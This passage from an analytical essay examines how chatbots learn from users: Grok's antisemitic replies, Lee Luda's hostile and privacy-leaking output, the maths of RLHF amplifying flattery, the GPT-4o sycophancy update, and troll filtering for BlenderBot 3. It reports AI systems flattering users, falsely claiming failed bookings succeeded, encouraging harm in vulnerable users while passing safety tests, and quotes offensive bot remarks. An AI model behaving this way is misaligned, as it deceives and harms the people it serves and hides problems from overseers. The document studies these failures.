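On this account, Grok's mechanism resembles Tay's "repeat after me" more than SimSimi's lessons, because the users' words affected the reply immediately, without having to enter a database or change the model. But "repeat after me" made Tay copy the words, so a troll had to write the whole offensive tweet. With Grok, setting the tone could be enough, because the model composed new words in the same spirit.

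The model's material most likely came from the enormous body of text on which xAI had trained it. *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (The Post Millennial, 2025) reproduces a statement in which xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". That may be true of what triggered the posts. But an instruction to match a thread's tone can produce Nazi jokes only if the model can write them and does not refuse, and xAI did not report what other models would have done with the same three lines. The line about offending people came from the company, so users cannot be blamed for it.

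Some users got such replies to neutral questions. Axios describes people who asked Grok what it meant by "every damn time", a phrase that antisemites use about Jewish surnames. One answer included the words "You know the type". The thread already contained Grok's earlier reply, and an instruction to reflect the context would apply to that too, so one bad reply could make another more likely.

At about 6 p.m. on the day of the posts, Grok itself called them an error "from an earlier model iteration", according to PolitiFact (2025). xAI later blamed the instructions, not the model. If the company was right, Grok's account of itself was unreliable, as was Cleverbot's claim to be human.

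xAI could stop the behaviour by deleting a few lines of instructions, because the users' posts had not become part of Grok. An insult that a pupil has taught SimSimi remains there until somebody finds it.

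## Lee Luda and the prejudice in private messages

Lee Luda's sentences came from private messages that people had sent to partners and friends before the chatbot existed. The writers were not testing a machine or showing off to a forum, as many of Tay's users were. When Luda called lesbians "disgusting" in January 2021, it was using words that someone had typed to a person they knew, though not necessarily about lesbians.

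### Love advice and 9.4 billion messages

Scatter Lab collected the messages through two apps, Science of Love and Text At. A woman who wondered whether a man liked her could export their conversation from KakaoTalk and upload it to Science of Love. The app estimated his interest from how quickly he replied, which of them usually wrote first, and the phrases and emojis they used. An analysis cost about $4.50. It required both sides of the conversation, so she gave Scatter Lab his messages along with her own.

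The company used these conversations in two ways, according to the regulator's findings in the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. It trained Luda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users, which presumably taught the program what sort of reply suits what sort of message. Luda's replies came only from a store of about 100 million messages by women in their twenties, so men's messages could affect which reply the program chose but not its wording.

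The store was about 1 percent the size of the training data, but it was large enough to contain many messages on rare topics. If one message in 100,000 was about lesbians, Luda had 1,000 to choose from.

The writers roughly matched Luda's persona, a 20-year-old female student, in age and sex, but those traits do not show whether a person's remarks are kind. Microsoft had also given XiaoIce the persona of a young woman, but it tried to keep only lines that suited her manner too.

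### Three weeks in public

Scatter Lab launched Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, and it attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. Some users soon posted hostile replies they had received from Luda. Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* quotes several of them ("Iruda" is another spelling of Luda). Luda said that Black people "look creepy" and called the subway seats reserved for pregnant women "disgusting". When a user asked, "What if someone is disabled?", it replied, "They inevitably have to die."

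Luda also sent people what looked like strangers' personal details. The AI Incident Database's *AI Chatbot 'Lee Luda' and Data Ethics* (2021) mentions names, addresses and bank account numbers. *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes users who raised an everyday subject, such as the address for a chicken delivery, and got private information they hadn't asked for. The paper suggests that the model may have reconstructed it. A simpler explanation is that couples send each other addresses when they order dinner, and a retrieval-based chatbot found one of those messages.

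Scatter Lab told the press that it had removed names, nicknames, all numbers and any English text that might belong to an email address. But a street name or nickname in Korean script contains no digits or English letters, so it could survive if the software did not recognise it. The regulator later found that the company had trained the algorithms without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. Both accounts could be true if Scatter Lab cleaned the store of replies but not the training data, though it would still have cleaned the replies poorly.

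The company suspended Luda on 11 January 2021 and apologised for the bot's remarks about minorities. According to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, the company announced four days later that it would destroy the bot's database and conversation model once the official investigations were over.

### Where the hostile replies came from

Scatter Lab said that Luda's hostile language came from the original data, not from the people who talked to it during those weeks. Somebody must have typed each of the bot's sentences, but the writer may have been discussing something else. The company described the database as a collection of independent sentences, and many sentences fit almost any subject when taken out of context. A woman might have typed "disgusting" about a cockroach and "they look creepy" about a friend's dolls. If the program used those sentences to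 answer questions about minorities, its answers would express a prejudice that she had never expressed in those messages.

One reply is harder to explain in this way. Luda had said that it hated LGBTQ people, and when the user asked why, it answered, "It's creepy, and I would rather die than to date a lesbian." The answer specifically mentions lesbians, so if Luda retrieved it whole, someone had written it about them. That person may have been joking or repeating what somebody else had said, but the hostility was in the messages before Luda used them.

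The program may also have favoured replies that agreed with the user. It learned from chats between friends and couples, where someone who writes "Isn't he awful?" often gets the reply "Yes, awful". Suppose the store held 1,000 replies about some minority, 100 of them hostile. A program that picked among them at random would give a hostile reply one time in ten. A program that had learned to agree would nearly always answer "Don't you hate them?" with a hostile reply and "Aren't they nice?" with one of the others. A screenshot of the first exchange would make the people who wrote the replies look far more prejudiced than they were.

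No published test shows whether Luda behaved like this. The question about disabled people does not obviously invite a hostile answer. For most of the other replies, Buaeri gives the subject of the question but not its wording, so some users may have asked leading questions.

Others were baiting the bot. Cho and colleagues studied 639 screenshots of conversations posted between 1 and 8 January 2021 on a Luda forum at DC Inside, a Korean site similar to Reddit. They ended the sample there because they wanted posts from before trolls arrived in large numbers. From the users' messages and the titles of their posts, they judged that 49 percent had not been testing Luda. About 20 percent were testing its response to hate speech, sexual harassment or social issues. Most of the rest were checking its technical abilities or trying to train it as a submissive girlfriend.

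In some of the conversations that involved hate speech or social issues, Luda raised the controversial subject first, and astonished users reported this to the forum. Cho and colleagues do not say how many. People who post screenshots are unlikely to be typical users, and the researchers agreed only moderately about who was testing the bot, but even a few such cases show that Luda could be offensive without being baited. If Scatter Lab's account is right, trolls could not add hostile sentences to the store, only draw out those already there. Baiting helps to explain why the public saw so many hostile replies so soon.

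Luda's prejudiced replies got past the company because its filtering was poor. Scatter Lab blocked discriminatory terms as it discovered them during Luda's trial, and added more keywords after the complaints. But "disgusting" is not a slur, and blocking it would also have stopped Luda from complaining about bad food. To catch the reply about lesbians, the filter would have had to check the user's question and Luda's answer together.

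The messages probably contained some prejudice that the filter let through. The chatbot's tendency to agree and users' baiting may have made hostile replies more frequent, but the evidence does not show by how much. Scatter Lab could have found out more by tracing each hostile reply to its original conversation. This would have shown whether a hostile reply about lesbians was originally written about them or was written about something else, such as a cockroach, and wrongly matched to the user's message.

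The company could also have asked Luda the same question many times in hostile, friendly and neutral wording. If Luda had been hostile only after hostile wording, it would have been agreeing with its users. If it had often been hostile after neutral wording too, the problem would have been in the stored replies or in how the program ranked them. To measure the effect of baiting, Scatter Lab would have needed a random sample of all Luda's conversations, including the ordinary ones that nobody posted. Destroying the database protects the people who wrote the messages but makes the replies much harder to trace.

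Even fully tracing Luda's replies to their source messages would not reveal what young Korean women think of lesbians. The messages came from people who wanted an app's opinion on their relationships, which left out everyone who never used such an app. They avoided the distortions that come from talking to a machine, but private conversation has others, because people say things to a partner that they don't quite mean and trust the partner to know that.

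### What the writers had agreed to

On 28 April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, about $92,900, on Scatter Lab for eight violations of the country's privacy law. It was the commission's first action against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* lists several of the violations. The company had collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent, processed information about people's sex lives without asking for separate consent, and kept the data of users who had closed their accounts. It had also used KakaoTalk messages for a purpose beyond the one it had collected them for.

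Scatter Lab argued that its users had consented. The apps' privacy policies mentioned "new service development", and the company treated logging in as agreement. The commission decided that users could not have expected from those words that their messages would go into a chatbot. Park (2021), in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, notes that the commission also reasoned that the new service could reveal a user's conversations to other people. That goes beyond what someone agrees to by letting a company study her messages to improve an app.

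Park, a lawyer, also explains that companies write such vague clauses because they often decide how to use text long after collecting it, when it is difficult to go back and ask everyone for permission. Korean law makes some allowance for pseudonymised data, from which a company has removed the details that identify people. But Park points out that finding every such detail in free text is extremely hard. For example, Scatter Lab had published 1,431 KakaoTalk messages, along with some of its models, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The messages still contained 22 first names and 34 names of districts or neighbourhoods.

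A collective lawsuit began with about 300 plaintiffs, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in their favour on 12 June 2025. According to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court found no clear and meaningful consent. The court also rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training Luda counted as scientific research, which would have made consent unnecessary.

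The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person, about $73 to $290. Scatter Lab appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*), and Hogan Lovells still listed the judgment as under appeal in April 2026. The awards are small, but they are far larger than the commission's penalty, which came to about 170 won for each of the 600,000 users. If all of them had sued and received the minimum award, Scatter Lab would have owed 60 billion won, roughly 580 times the penalty.

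According to the essay in the AI Incident Database, the apps asked the user who uploaded a chat for permission, but not the other person in the conversation. That person had not even logged in, so a woman whose boyfriend wanted advice could have supplied some of Luda's lines without having heard of Scatter Lab.

Privacy law deals mainly with whether a message exposes the person who wrote it. If Scatter Lab had removed every name, the woman who wrote that she would rather die than date a lesbian would have been safe from exposure, but Luda could still have sent her remark to a lesbian. She had made it to one person who knew her, could tell whether she was serious, and could argue if she was. Luda presented it to strangers as the opinion of a friendly student. The woman had never agreed to speak for that character, and users had no way of knowing that a real person had written the remark.

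Proper consent would not have removed the prejudice, since bigoted people can also agree to share their messages. It might have changed what people wrote afterward, because most of us are more careful when strangers may be reading. But careful messages would have sounded less like conversation between friends, which is what the developer wanted from private chats.

### The second Luda

Luda returned in 2022 with a model that composed its replies. To reduce bias, Scatter Lab discarded all the old training data and used new data without specific information about gender or age, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI*. It also added a model that checks users' messages for sexual content, aggression and bias. When it finds any of these, Luda avoids the subject or sends a prepared reply. For example, if a user attacks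 a minority, Luda may answer, "Isn't that a prejudice?"

These changes address some of the first version's faults better than others. A model that writes its own sentences is less likely to send a stranger's address, though it can still reproduce text it has memorised. Leaving out the writers' age and gender does not make a hostile sentence less hostile. The new check applies to what the user says, so a question like "What if someone is disabled?", which contains no abuse, might well pass. The answer would then depend on what the model had learned.

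The obvious test is to ask the second Luda, in several wordings, the questions that drew hostile replies from the first, and count how many of its replies are hostile. The Asia Business Daily gives no such results, but it reports that people chat with Luda for an average of about 16 minutes a day, which shows that they like talking to it.

Scatter Lab also decided what makes a good conversation and built the training data to match. It wanted replies with vivid emotion rather than obvious answers. When a user admits to being bad at singing, for example, the new Luda says it doesn't matter, because the user only sings for fun. Luda's warmth therefore reflects the company's taste as well as the habits of the people whose messages it learned from.

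## From copying what users say to training on what users like

A chatbot that learns from approval can produce replies its users would never have written, as long as the users like them. It can also exaggerate their tastes, turning a slight preference into something it does almost every time, whereas imitation reproduces a crowd's habits in roughly their existing proportions.

### Matching a crowd and maximising its approval

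Suppose people show a chatbot their poems, and it can answer with flattery or a frank opinion. If 55 percent of people would flatter the poet, a model that learns to predict what people write minimizes its average error by giving flattery a probability of 55 percent. A model that imitated people perfectly would therefore flatter poets as often as people do.

RLHF has a different goal. In its usual form, the training looks for the model that makes this quantity as large as possible:

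average reward − β × distance from the starting model.

The reward is the reward model's score for a reply. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the new model and the starting model give to the same replies, and is zero if those probabilities are identical. The number β sets how heavily the distance is penalized. A low β lets the new model move further from the starting model to get a higher reward.

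For any given message, the best possible solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Here y is a possible reply, π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and π(y) is its probability after training. The reward for the reply is r(y), and exp(r(y)/β) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power r(y)/β. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need scaling to make the probabilities of all replies add up to 1.

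If the only possible replies are a flattering one and a frank one, training under this formula multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(d/β), where d is the reward for flattery minus the reward for frankness. At those odds, the reward gained by flattering people slightly more often would exactly equal the penalty for the added distance.

Now suppose that users who see both replies prefer the flattering one 55 percent of the time. Under the usual assumption about how raters choose, this gives a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A model that started at even odds then flatters people 88 percent of the time. If β is 0.05, it multiplies the odds by about 55, and the model flatters people 98 percent of the time. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

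| Flattery before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 1% | 7% | 36% |

In the most extreme case, 45 percent of users prefer frankness but get it only 2 percent of the time. If 55 percent had preferred frankness, the same training would have made flattery rare, so the result depends on which side has the slight majority.

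These percentages describe an idealized case. Real training stops short of the best solution, and the reward model learns from a limited number of ratings. The effect of a particular β also depends on the scale of the rewards.

With β at 1 and an even start, training happens to reproduce the crowd's own 55 percent. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this "preference matching" and proposes a different penalty to achieve it. With no penalty, the model would give only the majority's answer, even where users hold opposed preferences. The proposal is meant for questions of opinion with no single correct answer. It would not help a poet who wants to know whether a poem is ready to send to a magazine, because flattering 55 percent of poets regardless of their poems is no more informative than flattering all of them.

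A developer can also leave the model unchanged, have it draft several replies and send the one with the highest reward score. XiaoIce's ranker did something similar with its stored sentences. With this method, only the order of the scores matters, not the size of the gaps between them. If a model is equally likely to write a flattering draft or a frank one, and every flattering draft scores even slightly higher than every frank one, the highest-scoring of four drafts will be flattering 94 percent of the time.

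### How often approval favours agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studied what happens when a user states a mistaken belief and the model can either agree with it or correct it. The paper proved that a small amount of training makes agreement more common if agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than corrections. With stronger training, the highest rewards matter more, so a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections earn more on average. A model that almost always corrects the mistake is harder to shift, as the bottom row of the table illustrates.

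To see how often rewards favour agreement, researchers added a wrong guess from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

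On most questions, then, the reward models scored truthful replies higher. When Shapira and colleagues had a model draft more replies and keep the one with the highest score, it agreed with users more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. Training on ratings can therefore make a model more honest in some conversations and more sycophantic in others.

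Sycophancy also differs from inheriting an opinion. Suppose half of a chatbot's users believe one thing and half believe the opposite. A model that copied them would express each view about half the time. But if people on both sides reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings can learn to tell each of them that they are right. Collecting ratings equally from the two sides would not prevent this. Cleverbot also tended to resemble the person it was talking to, but it did this by finding old conversations like the current one.

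Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Someone who believes a myth may prefer a reply that confirms it, while a stranger rating the same reply may know the myth is false. They did not test this, but if they are right, ratings from a chatbot's own users will encourage sycophancy more than ratings from paid workers who read other people's questions.

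### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

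OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that OpenAI combines several weighted reward signals and that the update had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

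An invented example shows how a new signal can have this effect. The primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.10 below a frank one, while users' thumbs ratings score it 0.20 above. With 80 percent of the weight on the primary signal and 20 percent on the thumbs, the combined gap is −0.08 + 0.04, or −0.04. If β is 0.05 and the model was equally likely to give either reply before training, it then flatters people 31 percent of the time. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60 percent, the gap becomes −0.06 + 0.08, or +0.02, and flattery rises to 60 percent, even though the primary signal still scores the flattering reply 0.10 lower.

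Besides training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they might have caused the problem. Neither of OpenAI's explanations reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so we can't say how much of the flattery came from user feedback.

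Before the release, the model did well on standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response and later called this decision "the wrong call".

That response was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn a thumbs up. A good result could mean that the replies had improved, or only that the model had become better at pleasing people. The company also looked at usage and at which of two replies people preferred, but flattery might improve those figures too. XiaoIce's measure, conversation turns per session, had a similar weakness.

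OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics were good. It could undo the update quickly because it still had the previous model. But it could not have repaired the new model by deleting flattering sentences, as the makers of a retrieval-based chatbot might have done, because the flattery did not come from stored replies.

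### A laboratory warning from 2024

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on user feedback alone in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on those with especially good or bad ratings, then started another round. Their method used single replies marked good or bad, as with a thumbs up or down, and did not need pairs of replies to the same message.

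They tested four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Help with a booking | No mention that the booking had failed | Claim success, or discourage the trip |
| Advice about a risky act | Doing it and enjoying the result | Leave out the drawbacks |
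| Politics | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

In the experiment, rewards from simulated users overcame the model's safety training. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The researchers had set up the simulated users to reward this behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how often real people would reward it.

In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to those users and appropriate advice to the other 98 percent. It distinguished them by details about the user in the conversation. At first these details suggested that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues report that the result held even when the details didn't suggest this.

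The formula for the best solution helps explain why so few users were enough, because it applies separately to each message and the conversation before it. If those words show what kind of person is talking, the model can give that person a different reply without losing any reward from the others. The size of the susceptible group therefore matters little, as long as the training data include enough of its ratings. A small group could dominate a subject in Cleverbot's log if most users never raised it, whereas here a small group's ratings determine how the model treats people like them, who are also the most likely to be harmed by that treatment.

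Such behaviour is easy to miss in a random sample, like a few hostile lines in a large log. When 2 percent of the users in training were susceptible, the model scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This made the model look safer on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up 75 percent of the data. They also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before training, which worked better in some cases. In the booking conversations, however, the trained model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of their plans, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder for the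 second model to detect as harmful.

The study's main limitation is that no real person took part. Williams and colleagues admit that the conversations about risky acts were unrealistic, but they argue that their results matter if even a small minority of real users rate replies as the simulated ones did. That argument is strongest for the therapy conversations, where they tested such a minority. They found similar harmful behaviour in other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

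The GPT-4o update supports the warning that training on users' approval can make a model more flattering. OpenAI did not report that the model singled out susceptible people, so the update is not evidence of targeting. The company had also combined users' ratings with other rewards, which should limit the worst behaviour if they are weighted heavily enough.

### What real users reward

Meta has tested this kind of training on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people can add to replies from the company's chatbot, Meta AI. Only about one reply in 1,000 received a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one, then combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They compared a version that gave no weight to hearts with two that did, using at least a million messages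 for each.

The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 percent more of them, an increase from the original 1,000 per million replies to about 1,280. The increase is unlikely to be chance, but it affects only a tiny fraction of replies. That version's helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. A more moderate version received 9.7 percent more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by only 4 percent.

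The model became more cheerful, but it also overused goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending love!" Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one as an average message. In the version that gave hearts the most weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.8 percent. Sometimes the model said goodbye when the user had only greeted it, or repeated it turn after turn.

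This is a different failure from a chatbot that won't let its users leave. XiaoIce's makers counted turns, which rewarded keeping a conversation going, while Meta counted hearts, which rewarded ending it warmly. Users supplied the data, but each company's choice of what to count influenced its chatbot's manners. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model, which was trained on hearts, was bad at telling true replies from false ones. It sometimes penalised proper refusals too, because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down.

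Users sometimes give a thumbs up to conversations that could do them more serious harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. They looked for conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs, let the chatbot make moral judgments for them, or act against their own values. These conversations received a larger share of thumbs up than average. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the severe form of each risk appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

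When a conversation contained signs that the harm had happened, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. If a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, the share of thumbs up was still above average. Someone who now believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to mark the chatbot down, because they think it was right. But if a user had acted on the chatbot's advice or judgment in a way that went against their values, such as by sending a message it wrote, the share of thumbs up was well below average, probably because users often expressed regret in those conversations.

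The study can't show that people prefer harmful replies as such, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations that invited harmful replies and had Claude draft up to 32 answers to each. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not change the rate of harmful ones much. That result is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but Sharma and colleagues point out that the reward model did not reliably discourage harmful answers.

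### What users' corrections add

A thumbs up shows that a user liked a reply, but not why. A message such as "you left out the second step" says what was wrong, and a developer or a model can often check whether the complaint is correct. Research published in 2026 suggests that users' follow-up messages can improve a model even when they contain no rating.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on users' replies without a reward model. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model says yes but adds that water is wet, and the user complains about the extra words. The researchers then show the model this complaint alongside the original question and calculate how likely it would now be to write each word of its old answer. Training adjusts each word's probability in future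 answers in the same direction as the complaint did. In the example, training keeps the "yes" and makes the rest of the answer less likely.

The model imitates what it would have written if it had been given the user's complaint beforehand, whereas Cleverbot would have copied the complaint.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using about 14,000 conversations from a selection of WildChat that favours those containing feedback. The model improved modestly on all five main benchmarks, with its score for following instructions rising from 83.9 to 85.0. With randomly chosen WildChat conversations, the gains were smaller and its score for mathematics and coding fell slightly. When the researchers trained a still smaller model only to imitate the chatbot's side of the selected conversations, its score on one general test fell from 37.9 to 18.9. The chatbot's answers came from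 older OpenAI models, and users had been dissatisfied in more than half of the conversations.

These benchmarks test whether a model answers well and follows instructions, but not whether it gives in to a user who is wrong. That matters because the method depends on how the model responds to a complaint. If the model abandons a correct answer when someone objects, it will treat the correct words as less likely after the objection, and training will teach it to avoid them in future. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. False ratings pose the same danger.

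They also tested how fast a model could adapt to one person. Another language model played a user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's more than 85 percent of the time, and after 200, more than 95 percent. When the user's taste reversed, the model soon adapted again. Such fast adaptation is useful for matters of style but would be worrying if the user wanted agreement.

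Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether user feedback gives a model information it could not work out for itself. They took answers from a strong OpenAI model and introduced errors, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. They then asked two other models to improve the answers, with and without feedback from a simulated user. They repeated the comparison with 1,000 real complaints and corrections from public collections of conversations. A language model judged whether each new answer had fixed the problem.

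| Errors and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Introduced errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

A model predictably does better after someone points out its mistake. The more important finding is that the language models developers often use as judges in place of people can miss the improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the cases in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and had a strong model choose the better of the two answers. For the real complaints, it chose the corrected answer in only 34 percent of cases for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one. A developer who relied on that judge might wrongly conclude that users' feedback was worthless, because the judge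 missed problems that users had noticed.

The results are less certain for real complaints than for the introduced errors. A person checked a sample of the automatic decisions about whether an answer had fixed the problem, and agreed with them closely for the introduced errors but only weakly for the real complaints. The researchers had also removed praise, as well as requests that reflected only personal taste, such as asking for a vegan recipe after receiving an ordinary one. The results therefore support learning from corrections but provide little evidence about the value of a thumbs up.

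### How developers use feedback and test for flattery in 2026

Human feedback is still central to training, according to Sharma and colleagues, but developers now often combine it with examples that models generate from a written statement of how they should behave. Such a statement can require a model to correct a mistaken user even if the user would prefer agreement. The chatbot then gets more of its values from the company that wrote the statement and fewer from the crowd.

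User feedback also supplies test questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. The company gave the new model the same conversations and checked whether it repeated the reported error or made any other. It found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This use of feedback doesn't reward the model for pleasing users, because the test scores its answers on accuracy.

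OpenAI also used simulated users to test whether the model encouraged people to depend on it emotionally. These users changed their messages in response to its replies, so the test could reveal problems that emerge only in a long conversation. Williams and Carroll had trained models to please simulated users, whereas OpenAI used them to look for unsafe replies. GPT-6 Astra again did better than its predecessor. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so the results do not show how often such problems occur in ordinary use. Emotional dependence also differs from sycophancy, since a model can agree with a false claim about history without encouraging anyone to rely on it for company.

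Anthropic measures both sycophancy and its opposite, "wet blanket" replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. In June 2026, it reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that wet blanket replies had become slightly more common. A test that only counted agreement would not have detected the second change. A chatbot that criticised every poem would pass such a test, even though poets would learn no more from it than from constant praise.

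## Separating helpful users from hostile ones

A company that trains a chatbot on public feedback will train it partly on feedback from trolls. After the embarrassment of Microsoft's Tay, Meta still looked for a way to learn from the public. It opened BlenderBot 3 to visitors in August 2022, collected their ratings, and tried to remove those from trolls before training on the rest.

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a website where adults in the United States could talk to a chatbot. Users had to accept that Meta might publish their conversations with identifying details removed, but they could untick a box to keep a conversation private. They could give each of the bot's messages a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A thumbs down opened a list of reasons, such as that the message was off topic, nonsensical or rude. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could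 have done better.

BlenderBot 3 did not change while people were talking to it. Meta planned to train later versions on large batches of data, so the model could not pick up a troll's slogan and repeat it to another user the same day. The delay also gave researchers time to inspect the data. A separate safety classifier checked both the user's message and the bot's reply, and the bot changed the subject if the classifier flagged either one.

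### Judging a message or judging a user

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied how to find the bad feedback in such a batch. In their test, simulated users each labeled about ten real messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learned from the labels. "Helpers" always gave the correct label. Ordinary trolls reversed 80 percent of their labels, and other trolls misbehaved in other ways.

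One type of filter checks each message separately. It divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses the model to predict the labels in the remaining part. It then removes any message where the user's label differs from the prediction. Another type removes everything from any user who disagrees with the model too often. The most successful filter combined the two, removing the worst users entirely and then the suspicious labels of everyone else.

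A softer version gives each message x the score

αf(x) + (1 − α)g.

Here f(x) is the probability the model gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other messages, and α sets how much the message itself counts. Suppose α is 0.5, the filter removes labels that score below 0.5, and the model gives a label a probability of 0.6. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.75 and the label stays. If they average 0.3, the score is 0.45 and the filter removes it.

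The table gives the classifier's error rate when half the users were helpers and the other half were of the type shown. The rate is the average of its error rates on safe and unsafe messages, so guessing would give 50 percent.

| The other half | What they do | No filter | By message | By user and message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers | Label correctly | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Trolls | Reverse most labels | 31% | 19% | 12% |
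| Master trolls | Reverse most labels, on difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 11% |
| Safe trolls | Call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| Unsafe trolls | Call everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% |
| Lazy trolls | Label carelessly | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| Gaslight trolls | Send only disguised abuse and call it safe | 21% | 31% | 28% |

A user's record helps because trolls repeat themselves. One strange label may be a mistake, but eight out of ten are unlikely to be. When there were no trolls, the combined filter raised the error rate only slightly, from 4 to 5 percent.

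But the filter threw out a lot of good data. With ordinary trolls, only 54 percent of the messages it removed should have been removed, and with safe trolls only 40 percent. The classifier could tolerate this loss because plenty of correct labels remained.

The method also depends on most labels being correct. If half the users reverse 80 percent of their labels, 40 percent of all labels are wrong, and a model trained on them still learns more correct labels than wrong ones. If most labels were wrong, the same procedure would presumably classify the helpful users as trolls.

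No filter worked against gaslight trolls, who sent abuse without obvious swear words. No helper in the test labelled such abuse correctly, so the model probably learned to treat it as safe and agreed with the trolls.

Ju and colleagues also tried the softer filter on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3 users. Again, considering a user's other messages made it easier to find bad messages.

### Hostile conversations with BlenderBot 3

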